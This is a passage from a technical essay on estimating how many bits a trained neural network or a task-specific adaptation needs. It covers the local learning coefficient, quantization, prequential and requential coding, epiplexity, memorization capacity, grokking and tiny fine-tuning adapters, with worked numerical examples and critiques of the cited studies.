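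Over a narrow range, a linear relationship in the number of levels is hard to distinguish from a linear relationship in the number of bits. If the number of levels doubles along a perfectly straight line with evenly spaced points, a line fitted to the number of bits still has an R² of about 0.99. If the number of levels quadruples, the R² is about 0.97. A high R² for levels is therefore compatible with a nearly linear relationship in bits, but it does not confirm the formula.

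The fits also cover only part of training. Urdshals and colleagues excluded all checkpoints after step 90,000 because the original training runs seemed unstable, and they excluded step 90,000 itself for the 14- and 70-million-weight models because quantization failed there. They also left some of the remaining checkpoints out of the fitted lines.

### The size of the estimates

The theory describes the limit as ε approaches zero, but the tolerance in this experiment was 0.5. At that value log₂(1/ε) is 1, so the formula gives λ/d bits per weight, which cannot exceed half a bit. The estimated LLCs were in the hundreds. An LLC of 200 for the largest model would imply a total of 200 bits for its 6.9 billion weights. The constants the formula omits could account for part of this mismatch, but Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values for large networks among the serious problems with LLC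 estimation.

The settings made low estimates almost unavoidable, whatever the true LLC was. With nβ fixed at 30, an estimate of 200 means that the sampled weights had an average loss 6.7 higher than the trained network's. That increase is 13 times the tolerance used for quantization, and it would bring a language model close to random guessing. An estimate of one million would require an average increase of more than 33,000, so the method could hardly have returned one.

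Watanabe's theory recommends β = 1/log n, but Urdshals and colleagues could not get stable estimates with it, and other choices of β change the result. So they mostly compare checkpoints of a single model under the same settings, and hope that any bias affects all of them alike. Their estimates can't show that one Pythia model is simpler than another of a different size.

### Shared causes of the correlation

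Within each model, the LLC and the critical number of levels both tend to rise during training. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the number of levels looks much the same plotted against the training step as against the LLC. Many other quantities that grow steadily during training would also correlate with the number of levels. Both the LLC and the critical number of levels are measured by disturbing the weights and recording the rise in loss, so they could agree even if the volume law did not hold at these tolerances. Comparing networks with the same amount of training but different LLCs would be a stronger test.

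Such a test could usefully vary the learning rate. In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025), models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had similar quantization errors. The error rose sharply when the learning rate fell at the end of training, regardless of the number of tokens. Lau and colleagues found that ResNet-18 had a higher LLC when they trained it with a lower learning rate. If language models behave the same way, a falling learning rate could raise both Pythia measurements. This would support the link between the LLC and quantization but weaken Kumar and colleagues' suggestion that rounding does more harm after longer training because the weights hold more information.

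### How trained networks absorb rounding errors

A network can also have a large volume of good weights because of the way it handles errors. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) followed rounding errors through the 64 layers of Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Rounding most of its weights to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.019 to 0.040 on three sets of text. When they rounded a randomly initialized network with the same architecture, the weights changed by about as much as in the trained model, but the error in the final internal state was 5.5 times as large.

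In the trained model, the new error from each layer tended to point opposite to the error it received from earlier layers. Over the first 48 layers, this cancelled about half of the squared error that the layers would otherwise have added. When Chen and colleagues removed the cancellation in layers 17 to 48, the relative error at the end almost tripled.

Cancellation of this kind enlarges the region of good weights and so shortens the code based on its volume, but it doesn't necessarily make the learned function simpler. A network could use some of its units to correct errors, while an ordinary program that computed the same function exactly would not need that correction. If two networks have the same architecture, the one with the lower LLC needs fewer extra bits each time the tolerance halves, but the shortest program for its function could still be longer than the shortest program for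 the other network's function.

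## Description length read from the training run

Pruning, quantization and the LLC all start from a network's finished weights. Anyone with the same training program, settings, random seed and data could also rebuild those weights by repeating the training. A receiver who already had the data would need only the program, settings and seed, perhaps a few kilobytes in total. Almost any trained network therefore has a very short description given its data, however much it has learned. Measuring what a network learned from its data requires counting the bits needed to send the data, or using a proxy for that count.

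### Sending the data batch by batch

Prequential coding goes back to work by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier applied it to neural networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). The sender and receiver start with identical copies of an untrained network, P₀, and agree on the training program. The sender encodes the first batch of data, X₀, with an arithmetic coder that uses the network's own probabilities, so the batch takes about −log₂ P₀(X₀) bits. The receiver decodes it with the same network. Both then train their copies on the batch, which gives each of them the same new network, P₁, and they use P₁ for the next batch. After T batches, the length of the whole message is

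L = Σ −log₂ P_t(X_t)

which is the area under the loss curve, in bits. The receiver now has both the data and the trained network, although the sender never transmitted a weight. The two copies must match exactly, because even a small rounding difference between two processors could make the receiver decode the wrong data.

The sender encodes each batch before the network trains on it, so memorizing a batch does not shorten the code for that batch. Training shortens the code only when the network learns patterns that recur in later batches.

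Suppose the loss after t tokens is 3 + 10·t^−0.3 bits per token and training lasts for a billion tokens. The constant 3 is the unpredictability of the text, which training cannot remove. It accounts for 3 billion bits of the message, and the excess loss adds only 28.5 million, for a total of about 379 megabytes. If the network has 100 million weights, the message is nearly twice the network's raw size at 16 bits per weight, and almost all of the message describes the text.

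### The area above the final loss

To isolate the network, researchers often subtract the number of bits that the data would take if the receiver already had the final network, P_T. The estimate of the network's size is then

Σ (log₂ P_T(X_t) − log₂ P_t(X_t))

or the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at the final loss. In the example, the final loss is about 3.02 bits per token, so the data would take 3.02 billion bits. What remains is

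10 · (0.3/0.7) · (10⁹)^0.7 ≈ 8.6 million bits

or 1.1 megabytes. The same network quantized to 4 bits per weight takes up 50 megabytes, about 47 times as much.

Finzi and colleagues use this estimate in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They note that the area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for very simple data, where it falls at once and stays level. The area is large only when the loss falls substantially over a long period.

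They also explain why the estimate is only a heuristic. Both lengths in the subtraction are upper bounds, and if the second is too high, the difference is too low. Suppose the shortest description of the data, given the final network, is 1 per cent shorter than 3.02 billion bits. The argument then gives an upper bound of about 39 million bits for the network's description, rather than the estimated 8.6 million. Even if a description of the estimated length exists, the argument does not guarantee that a decoder could turn it into the network in about the time that training took.

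### Sending choices instead of data

A network would learn much the same things from different training batches drawn from the same source. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this freedom in choosing batches to build an actual code for a network alone.

The code describes a student network, and the sender also has a teacher, usually a network of the same architecture that is training on real data. At each step the student generates a numbered series of candidate batches from its own probabilities, using a seed that the sender and receiver share. The sender uses the teacher to choose one, by a rule that makes the chosen batch distributed as if the teacher had generated it, and transmits its number. The receiver regenerates the batch from the seed, without needing the teacher or the real data, and both train their copies of the student on it.

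Suppose the student considers 1,024 sentences equally likely, and the teacher considers only 128 of them possible, each equally likely. Sending one particular sentence with the student's code would take 10 bits. But about one candidate in eight is acceptable to the teacher, so sending the index of an acceptable candidate takes only about 3 bits plus a small overhead. This saves about 7 bits because the choice among the 128 sentences is left to chance.

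In general, if the teacher's distribution is Q_t and the student's is P_t, the average length of a message is at most

KL(Q_t‖P_t) + 2 log₂(1 + KL(Q_t‖P_t)) + 5.21

With large batches, the divergence is much larger than the other terms, so the student's size is close to the sum of the divergences over the whole run. That sum is roughly the area between the teacher's and student's loss curves on real data.

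Nobody could encode a network this way with large batches, because the sender would have to generate around 2^KL candidates for each batch, or about 10³⁰ for a divergence of 100 bits. Qiu and colleagues instead draw each batch directly from the teacher, which has the same effect on the student, and add up the divergences. This takes about 2.33 times as much computation as ordinary training. They prove that a code about as long as this sum exists, which is enough to establish an upper bound. For one network with 100 million weights, they estimate with 99 per cent probability that the true message would exceed the reported length by less than 1 per cent.

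The teacher should be better than the student but otherwise as similar to it as possible, because every difference adds bits to the description. Qiu and colleagues therefore average the teacher's weights over recent steps to remove noise. From time to time they also replace the teacher with a copy of the student, which they train on real data until it matches the old teacher's loss. The new teacher usually diverges less from the student than the old one did.

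The result is a valid code for the student, which may differ from the network one wants to measure. Measuring an existing network requires using it as the teacher, and the result then has the same limits as any other distillation.

### How the sizes compare with the weights

Qiu and colleagues compared the methods on networks with 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens of web text or small images. The prequential code was longer than the weights at 32 bits each, so it did not compress the network. The requential code used between a tenth and a hundredth as many bits per token as the prequential code, and was shorter than the weights at 4 bits each, by a wide margin on two of the three datasets. The area above the final loss was also much larger than the requential code length. Finzi and colleagues also found it typically several times larger, although the two measures mostly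 ranked similar datasets in the same order.

For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the requential code takes close to 1 bit per weight, about a quarter of the size at 4-bit quantization. The worked example gives a much lower figure, less than 0.09 bits per weight, because its loss curve is invented.

Qiu and colleagues tested networks of up to a billion weights on web text and found that larger networks took fewer bits to encode at the same loss. They also trained groups of one, two, four and eight networks and averaged the predictions within each group. The larger groups took fewer bits to match a single network's final loss, despite having up to eight times as many weights. For a fixed amount of data, these code lengths also give larger models better generalization bounds, whereas quantization gave larger Llama 2 models worse ones.

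Some of this advantage may come from computing time, since a larger student gives the decoder a more powerful program to run. Qiu and colleagues think it plausible that small networks would compress further if larger ones helped encode their training data. Their results therefore show that a large network can have a short description, but not that a small network with the same loss has a longer one.

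### Why repeating the training saves bits

Unpacking a quantized file takes a few operations per weight. Rebuilding a network from a requential code takes about as much computation as training it, roughly 6 operations per weight per token. For a network with 100 million weights trained on a billion tokens, that is about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, more than a billion times the number needed to unpack the file.

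All this work replaces stored bits. The decoder first regenerates the random initial weights from a seed, so they don't need to be stored. Qiu and colleagues consider a model with billions of weights trained on only a few examples. It must have a short description, but its weights are typically neither sparse nor low-rank, and they can be rounded only so far before the output changes.

A quantized file also has to store details that don't affect behaviour, such as the order of the units in a layer. Repeating the training recreates these details without extra bits, and a requential code saves more bits because it need not specify which of the many students that would have learned equally well from different random batches is produced.

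### Epiplexity and time limits

With enough time, a decoder could work from an even shorter description. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. A short program can therefore produce its trained network, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity is low. Finzi and colleagues object that this measure misses what AlphaZero learned, because the short program has to run for thousands of hours on specialized processors to produce the strategy.

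Their alternative is epiplexity, the amount of structure in data that someone with limited computing time can extract. For data X and a time limit T, they consider every program P that can calculate probabilities for X, and sample from them, within the limit. They choose the one that minimizes

|P| + E[−log₂ P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length in bits. This is the two-part code of MDL with a deadline. The epiplexity of X is the length of the winning program. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that still looks random to that program.

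The output of a secure pseudorandom generator has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program produces it. However, its time-bounded entropy is almost as high as that of coin tosses, and its epiplexity is close to zero.

Epiplexity depends on the data and the time limit, so it may differ from the description length of any network already trained. Finzi and colleagues estimate it by training networks of many sizes on different amounts of data. They calculate each network's description length from its training run, then choose the network that gives the shortest two-part code within the time limit, which must cover both training the network and evaluating the data. They search only neural networks with one kind of architecture and training, so a better program may exist.

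Allowing more computing time can make the best program shorter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at each step according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Networks that predicted the final state directly improved with more computing time, and for a while their estimated size grew. Once enough computing time was available, networks that wrote out the intermediate states did better, and the size of the best model dropped abruptly. They had probably learned to apply the rule step by step, which takes few bits to describe but many operations to run. Which of two solutions is simpler may therefore depend on the time limit.

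Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity on natural data, using 5 billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small images (a figure caption gives 1 billion). Their compute budget was 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess. The images had the most information overall, but over 99 per cent of it was random, mainly the exact values of pixels.

Qiu and colleagues later added two artificial datasets, random strings and a repeating pattern. The requential code measured little structure in either, more in images and the most in text. The prequential code was about equally long for random strings, images and text, because it includes the data. Quantized size depends mainly on the number of weights, so it would be nearly the same for all four datasets.

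### Choosing among the methods

| Method | What it measures | What it requires | Valid upper bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | A network close to the original | The finished weights | Yes |
| Prequential code | The network and its data together | The loss on each new batch | Yes |
| Area above the final loss | The network alone | The loss curve | No |
| Requential code | A student trained for the purpose | A teacher and a new training run | Yes |

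Quantization works on a network whose training records are lost, and it produces a file that people can use. Researchers can use a prequential code to compare how well different architectures and training methods compress the same data. Finzi and colleagues recommend the area under the loss curve and above the final loss for rough comparisons of datasets, especially when an expensive training run has already produced the curve. They recommend the requential code when accuracy matters more.

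None of these methods gives a convenient training objective. Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026) note in *Compositional Objectives* that neither prequential nor requential coding naturally gives a signal that takes little compute on each batch, which a training program would need in order to adjust the weights directly.

### One total for everything learned

The size calculated from a training run covers everything the network learned, so the total alone can't be used to predict which skills will benefit. Finzi and colleagues stress that epiplexity counts structure whatever its content. They trained models on chess games written with the final board position either before or after the moves. Putting the board first gave a higher epiplexity. After further training, those models were clearly better than the others at judging who was ahead, but no better at chess puzzles.

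Dividing the total among behaviours is also partly arbitrary. Suppose two skills share a component that takes 1,000 bits, and each needs another 200 bits of its own. Whichever skill the network learns first will seem to take 1,200 bits, and the other only 200. The total also doesn't go down when the network forgets something. Qiu and colleagues point out that their code only grows during training, so it may include information that the final network no longer contains.

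Comparing two runs that differ in a single behaviour would avoid having to divide one total, but the difference could easily be smaller than the noise. At 1 bit per weight, the code for a network with 100 million weights is 100 million bits long, so a 1 per cent error is a million bits. Qiu and colleagues' 1 per cent estimate covers only the randomness of the coding within one run. A different seed would also change the course of training, and therefore the total.

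## Memorized facts and learned rules under compression

If compressed size measures learning, it should change with what a network has learned. Researchers can test this by training the same architecture on different material, such as once on a rule and once on a list of random facts. Random facts are useful here because the experimenter knows in advance how many bits they contain.

### Shuffled labels and pixels

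If the labels of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images are shuffled, each label carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, because there are ten classes, and the whole list carries about 166,000 bits. A network that fits every shuffled label can be used to recover the list from the images, so except with tiny probability, the network can't be described in much less than 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. True labels set no such minimum, because they depend on the images in a regular way. The subspace network that gave Lotfi and colleagues their best CIFAR-10 bound in 2022 took up 1.2 kilobytes, enough to store fewer than 3,000 shuffled labels.

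Measured sizes increase with memorization, as expected. Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that networks that overfitted more took more bits to describe, and Lotfi and colleagues saw a similar effect when they shuffled labels or pixels. In Li and colleagues' experiments, random MNIST labels took 190,000 dimensions, far more than true labels did. At 32 bits per number, those dimensions come to about 6.1 million bits, or 37 times the minimum for 50,000 labels, so the method detected the randomness but greatly overestimated the information in the labels.

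Shuffling the pixels made a convolutional network's description longer, although the labels were as predictable as before. A longer description therefore does not necessarily mean that a network has memorized anything.

### Structured and random sequences

In their second 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They used short arithmetic formulas to generate 984 sequences of 30 integers, and made random sequences by drawing integers independently from the set that appeared in the structured ones. They trained one GPT-2 small network on each collection for 1,000 passes, then quantized both networks to fewer and fewer levels. The network trained on random sequences lost its accuracy on the training data far sooner.

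The smaller file had plenty of room for the random sequences, so lack of space does not explain their loss. Even if the sequences contained 1,000 different integers, each integer would carry about 10 bits, for a total of roughly 294,000 bits. At one bit per weight, the network's 124 million weights could store the sequences 400 times over. Training had apparently stored them in a form that depended on precise weights. The experiment therefore shows that memorized sequences are fragile under this quantizer, but it does not measure how many bits they need.

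### How many bits a weight can hold

Researchers can also use random facts to measure how much a network can store. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies. Because they drew the birthplaces, employers and other details at random, they could calculate how many bits of fact each model had learned. Models that saw every fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per weight, and models that saw it 100 times stored about 1. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce the stored knowledge, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to about 0.7 bits per weight, even though a 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of fact.

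In *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, John Morris and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the trained model to encode the strings. The total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit weights raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits were not used for memorization.

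These capacities limit how far any method can compress a network without losing memorized data. If a network with 100 million weights holds 3.6 bits of random data per weight, any version stored at 3 bits per weight must lose at least 60 million bits of that data. Models trained on ordinary text can be well below capacity. For models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, Qiu and colleagues' requential code later came to roughly 1 bit per weight, so the networks it describes can't contain much more random detail than that.

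### Grokking

In the experiments so far, each network learned either a rule or a list. In grokking, a single network switches from a list to a rule late in training. It first fits all its training examples while failing on new ones, and much later begins to get the new ones right. Its training accuracy is perfect before and after the switch, so a change in its compressed size can't come from fitting more of the training data.

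In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues measured compressed size throughout such runs. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113, in which the count returns to 0 after 112. Each operation has 113², or 12,769, possible problems. The networks trained on 20 per cent of the problems for addition and multiplication, and on 30 per cent for subtraction and division.

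DeMoss and colleagues compressed each checkpoint as follows:

1. A search program proposes a threshold τ, between 0 and 1, and a rounding step Δ.
2. A standard decomposition writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each with a number (its singular value) that gives its strength. The program keeps the fewest terms, starting with the strongest, whose singular values add up to at least a share τ of the total. It uses this shortened sum only if that takes fewer numbers than the original matrix.
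3. The program rounds every number to the nearest multiple of Δ.
4. It runs the altered network and rejects it if the loss has changed by ε or more.
5. If the network passes, bzip2, an ordinary file compressor, compresses the rounded numbers and the program records the file size.
6. The search program uses the result to propose better values of τ and Δ. After a fixed number of rounds, the smallest file gives the estimate.

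For example, a matrix of 128 rows and 512 columns has 65,536 weights. Each term of its sum takes 640 numbers, so keeping ten terms reduces the matrix to 6,400 numbers, while keeping more than 102 saves nothing.

The main experiments used a tolerance ε of 1. For a network that is almost certain of every correct answer, this allows the typical probability it assigns to those answers to fall to about 37 per cent. That is a loose standard, though still far above the 1 in 113 chance of guessing correctly at random.

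The measured size rose as the networks memorized the training problems and fell as they began to generalize. Networks trained without regularization (extra pressure during training towards simpler weights) never generalized, and their measured size stayed high. The rise and fall also appeared at other tolerances.

Weaker compression would have hidden the rise and fall in complexity during grokking. The size under bzip2 alone was nearly constant, because random detail left over from initialization and training took up most of the file. Rounding without the shortened sums gave sizes about twice as large. It also missed the rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay, a common method that shrinks all the weights, but without DeMoss and colleagues' own regularizer.

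The main result also has an advantage because training pushed the networks towards what the compressor handles best. DeMoss and colleagues' regularizer adds noise to the weights during training, which makes them easier to round, and penalizes matrices that need many strong terms, which makes the sums that represent them easier to shorten.

The final compressed size is also far larger than the rule. A plain list of the answers to the 2,554 addition problems in the training set would take about 2.2 kilobytes. DeMoss and colleagues say that their procedure compresses 30 to 40 times better than a naive one. At 32 bits each, the roughly 200,000 weights in the main matrices of a one-layer network would then compress to around 20 kilobytes or more. By this rough estimate, the network that has learned the rule is about ten times the size of the list of answers, even though the rule fits in a line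 of code. None of the networks was small enough for a non-vacuous bound. The procedure can detect the change from memorizing to generalizing, but it gives only a very loose upper bound on description length.

### Do Pythia's weights become simpler?

Urdshals and colleagues found that, over much of training, later Pythia checkpoints needed a finer quantization grid than earlier ones. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that the weights of Pythia-1B become algorithmically simpler during training and keep doing so after the loss has levelled off.

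Their method, QuBD, clips the most extreme 0.1 per cent of the weights and rounds the rest to 8 bits. It then splits each weight matrix into eight bit-planes, the first holding the leading bit of every weight, the second the next bit, and so on. QuBD cuts each plane into blocks of four by four bits and looks up the complexity of each pattern in a table. The table comes from running huge numbers of tiny programs, and a pattern counts as simple if many of them print it. The estimate for a plane is the sum, over its distinct patterns, of the pattern's complexity plus log₂ of the number of times it occurs. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues divide the total by the same estimate for random weights.

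QuBD never runs the network, so it has no loss tolerance and doesn't measure which bits affect the loss. Quantization tests only how much the loss rises when the weights change, so regular patterns in the bits don't affect the result. A network can therefore easily become more compressible by one measure and less compressible by the other.

If a matrix has weights spread evenly between −1 and 1, the leading bit of each 8-bit code shows which half of the range the weight is in, and the first bit plane looks random. If one weight then grows to 3 and is left unclipped, the range becomes −1 to 3. Its midpoint is now 1, so all the other weights fall in the lower half, and the first plane becomes almost entirely zeros and therefore very simple. The outlier also doubles the distance between grid points, so rounding adds more error to every other weight.

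Outliers strongly affect QuBD. In 100 trained image models, the median complexity of the first plane was 89 per cent of its value for random weights under the usual clipping, 78 per cent under lighter clipping and 35 per cent without clipping. But Bakhtiarifard and colleagues normally clip outliers, and Urdshals and colleagues also limited their effect by searching for the best range for their grid. The example shows that the two Pythia findings are compatible, but not that outliers explain them.

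QuBD also doesn't measure the size of a file from which the weights could be rebuilt. A matrix of 2,048 by 8,192 weights has 1,048,576 blocks per plane but only 65,536 possible patterns, so each pattern occurs about 16 times if the plane is random. QuBD counts each pattern once and adds about 4 bits for the repeats, without recording their positions. Describing such a plane exactly would take about 16.8 million bits, most of them to specify the order of the blocks. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate becomes less informative once nearly all the patterns have appeared, but argue that it can still rank large networks.

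The reported changes may also be small. In the four Pythia models they tested, the complexity of the first bit-plane stayed nearly flat for most of training, then fell. For their largest image classifier, they report a fall to about 5 per cent of the initial value in the text, but a ratio of about 96 per cent in a table. A fall *by* about 5 per cent is more plausible, because they generally found no reduction in the lower bit-planes. In their own grokking experiment, complexity stayed high until the network generalized and then fell, which agrees with DeMoss and colleagues' result.

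The quantization finding may also depend on the learning rate. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* followed SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, through 11 trillion tokens of training. After an early rise, the damage from 4-bit rounding stayed roughly constant while the learning rate was constant, then jumped when the learning rate fell. The paper also repeated Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a learning rate that stayed constant until a final drop. The damage no longer grew with more training tokens in a 160-million-weight model, and it grew more slowly in a 70-million-weight one.

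The falling learning rate also increased the curvature of the loss around the trained weights, so the same rounding error raised the loss more. Pythia's learning rate fell gradually over most of its training, so its later checkpoints had trained on more text and at a lower rate. Both Pythia measurements can therefore be correct, but neither shows whether the function the network computes became simpler or more complex. Running both methods on the same checkpoints, with the same clipping and several learning-rate schedules, would be a better test.

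### What compression discards first

Compression can remove a memorized fact before a learned rule even when the fact takes fewer bits to store. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 bits and reduces the loss by 5 bits on one token in a hundred, while a fact takes 20 bits and reduces the loss by 10 bits on one token in a million. Per bit of storage, the rule reduces the average loss 100 times as much as the fact. A compressor that minimizes file size within a limit on average loss should therefore delete the fact, and thousands of others like it, before the rule.

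Sara Hooker and colleagues documented this kind of selective loss in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) by comparing groups of pruned and unpruned image classifiers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but pruning did much more damage to some classes and images than to others. The affected images were often unusual, mislabelled or hard for people to classify. Unlike in the example above, real compressors don't rank facts by frequency, but pruning still did the most damage to rare cases.

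Tian Jin and colleagues reported a similar order for language models in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (2023). Shrinking a model by more than 30 per cent, by pruning it or training a smaller one, clearly reduced its recall of facts from training. Its ability to use information in the prompt largely survived reductions of 60 to 70 per cent.

Individual answers can change even when average accuracy does not. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and, after compression, gets 30 of those wrong and 30 others right. Its accuracy is still 70 per cent, but 60 answers have changed. Abhinav Dutta and colleagues (2024) called such changes flips in *Accuracy Is Not All You Need*, and found many of them in quantized models whose accuracy was almost the same as the original's. The number of flips rose with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and quantized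 models' predictions, which makes this divergence a better guide than accuracy to whether compression has preserved the model's behaviour. Many flips probably affect questions on which the model was nearly undecided, and these flips are weak evidence of lost knowledge.

Whether compression removes a behaviour can also depend on how the model learned it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied models that had been given further training to forget certain material. With methods that also tried to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained on average 21 per cent of that material before 4-bit quantization and 83 per cent after it. The extra training had changed the weights so little that rounding often erased the change and brought back the older behaviour.

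### What average loss leaves out

Under Sanyal and colleagues' stricter limit, the loss may rise by about 0.01 per token. Suppose a behaviour matters for one token in a million, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001, a thousandth of the limit. A network could lose a thousand such behaviours and stay within the limit, so the compressed size is an upper bound on the description length of a network that may lack all of them.

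Tightening the limit on average loss is an inefficient way to preserve these behaviours. The limit would have to be a thousand times stricter to guarantee that none of them disappears, and the compressor would use most of the extra bits to preserve small details of common predictions. Testing the behaviour on its own examples and setting a separate limit for it is better. If the compression method and search are fixed, adding a requirement can increase the measured size but never reduce it. Two researchers who compress the same network by the same method may therefore correctly report different sizes if one limits only average loss and the other also sets a limit for rare medical questions.

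## How many bits turn a pre-trained model to a task

Researchers can measure the description length of one behaviour given a pre-trained model's weights, without compressing the whole network. This conditional description length is often tiny compared with the model. In one experiment, about half a kilobyte of instructions was enough to make a 32-billion-weight model solve most of a set of school mathematics problems.

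### The shortest program given the weights

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, define a task T by its possible inputs, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A program's score on the task is its average over the inputs. The complexity of the task at score δ, written C(T_δ), is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ. If the program can also read a model's weights θ, the measure becomes

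C(T_δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ when given θ

The target score sets how much error is allowed, which matters because a program that is right 90 per cent of the time may be far shorter than one that is always right.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues call the difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) the information that the model contains about the task. They can't measure it, because C(T_δ) would require the shortest program that solves word problems without any model. The two quantities do obey

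C(T_δ) ≤ C(T_δ | θ) + K(θ) + constant

because a sender can always transmit the weights first and the short program afterwards.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues designed the measure to clarify the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. It holds that a language model learns almost all its knowledge in pre-training, and that later training mainly teaches it which format to use. Its supporters had pointed to successful fine-tuning on a thousand examples, adapters with few parameters, and well-chosen prompts, all of which are ways to write a short program. In the new terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks with a large C(T_δ) have a small C(T_δ | θ). Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cut-off for "small", so they report the whole trade-off between program length and score.

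### Data, adapters and prompts

Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they built many programs and measured each one's length and score. Some contain a few training examples, compressed with an arithmetic coder using the model's own probabilities. These programs decode each batch, train the model on it, and then answer the test questions. Others contain the weights of a low-rank adapter, stored at 16 bits each, or fewer if training also chooses the precision. The rest contain a compressed prompt of instructions and worked examples, which the program places before every question.

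The length of a program includes its Python script and its file of data, adapter numbers or prompt text. It excludes the Python language and its libraries, the model's weights and tokenizer, and the work of finding the program. An adapter trained on 395,000 mathematics examples therefore adds only its own bits to the length.

The models were SmolLM3 3B, Olmo3 7B and Olmo3 32B, all from the end of the first stage of pre-training. The tasks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; English-to-French translation; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas.

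Without help, the pre-trained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 per cent of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits raised Olmo3 32B's score to 72.2 per cent. If that program was prompt-based, its script took 3,704 bits and the prompt only about 650. Text takes few bits to encode when the model already assigns it a high probability. A program of 151 kilobytes (about 1.2 million bits) raised the same model's score to 78.4 per cent, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3 7B's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

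Prompts generally gave the best scores among the shortest programs, compressed training data among those of middling length, and adapters among the longest.

### Where post-training puts the bits

Reaching the best score from a pre-trained model usually took much longer programs. Olmo3 7B needed about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) for mathematics and 25 million (3.1 megabytes) for instruction following. SmolLM3 needed 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or about 6.2 gigabytes, for mathematics. Its three billion weights take up about the same space at 16 bits each, so the program probably contained a complete new set of weights. This length is a loose upper bound on the bits needed, and it reflects how hard it is to find short programs at least as much as how hard the task is.

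Vergara-Browne and colleagues got Olmo3 7B to 67.6 per cent in mathematics from its pre-trained weights, but no program they tried got it above 1.1 per cent from randomly initialized weights.

They then repeated the measurements on the post-trained versions of SmolLM3 and Olmo3 7B, which had been trained further to act as assistants. Lengthening the programs beyond about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) now made little difference, though the figure given in the paper's conclusion is less than a kilobyte. The best scores also rose. SmolLM3's best score in mathematics went from 58.4 to 82.8 per cent.

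The missing bits are now in the weights, which the receiver gets for free. If θ₁ is the pre-trained model and θ₂ the post-trained one, then

C(T_δ | θ₁) ≤ C(T_δ | θ₂) + K(θ₂ | θ₁) + constant

C(T_δ | θ₂) can therefore be small however much the model learned during post-training, because that learning is in the second term. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also acknowledge that both models' post-training included training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the fall.

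### Thirteen trained numbers

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2021), Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues introduced the idea that fine-tuning needs few adjustable numbers. They used the random-subspace method that Li and colleagues had applied to networks trained from scratch, but started from pre-trained weights. Adjusting 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa, an early language model, to reach 90 per cent of the performance of full fine-tuning on a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. Larger models tended to need fewer adjustable numbers after the same number of pre-training steps.

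Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. Even at rank 1, an ordinary low-rank adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model has about three million numbers. Their adapter, TinyLoRA, first breaks each weight matrix W into simple terms and keeps the strongest two. These give two short lists of directions, U and V, and a table of strengths, Σ. The adapted matrix is

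W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

where the P's are fixed random matrices of two rows and two columns, and training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u. The receiver can calculate U, Σ and V from the original weights and regenerate the P's from a seed. If every layer uses the same v's, then u numbers determine the change to the whole model, and u can be as small as one.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on GSM8K's 7,500 training problems using GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the more successful answers more likely. For comparison, they also trained the model to imitate written solutions. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The model scored 76 before training.

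| Trained numbers | Reinforcement learning | Supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

Thirteen 16-bit numbers take 26 bytes. Supervised training needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to do equally well, and worked best with at least a million numbers.

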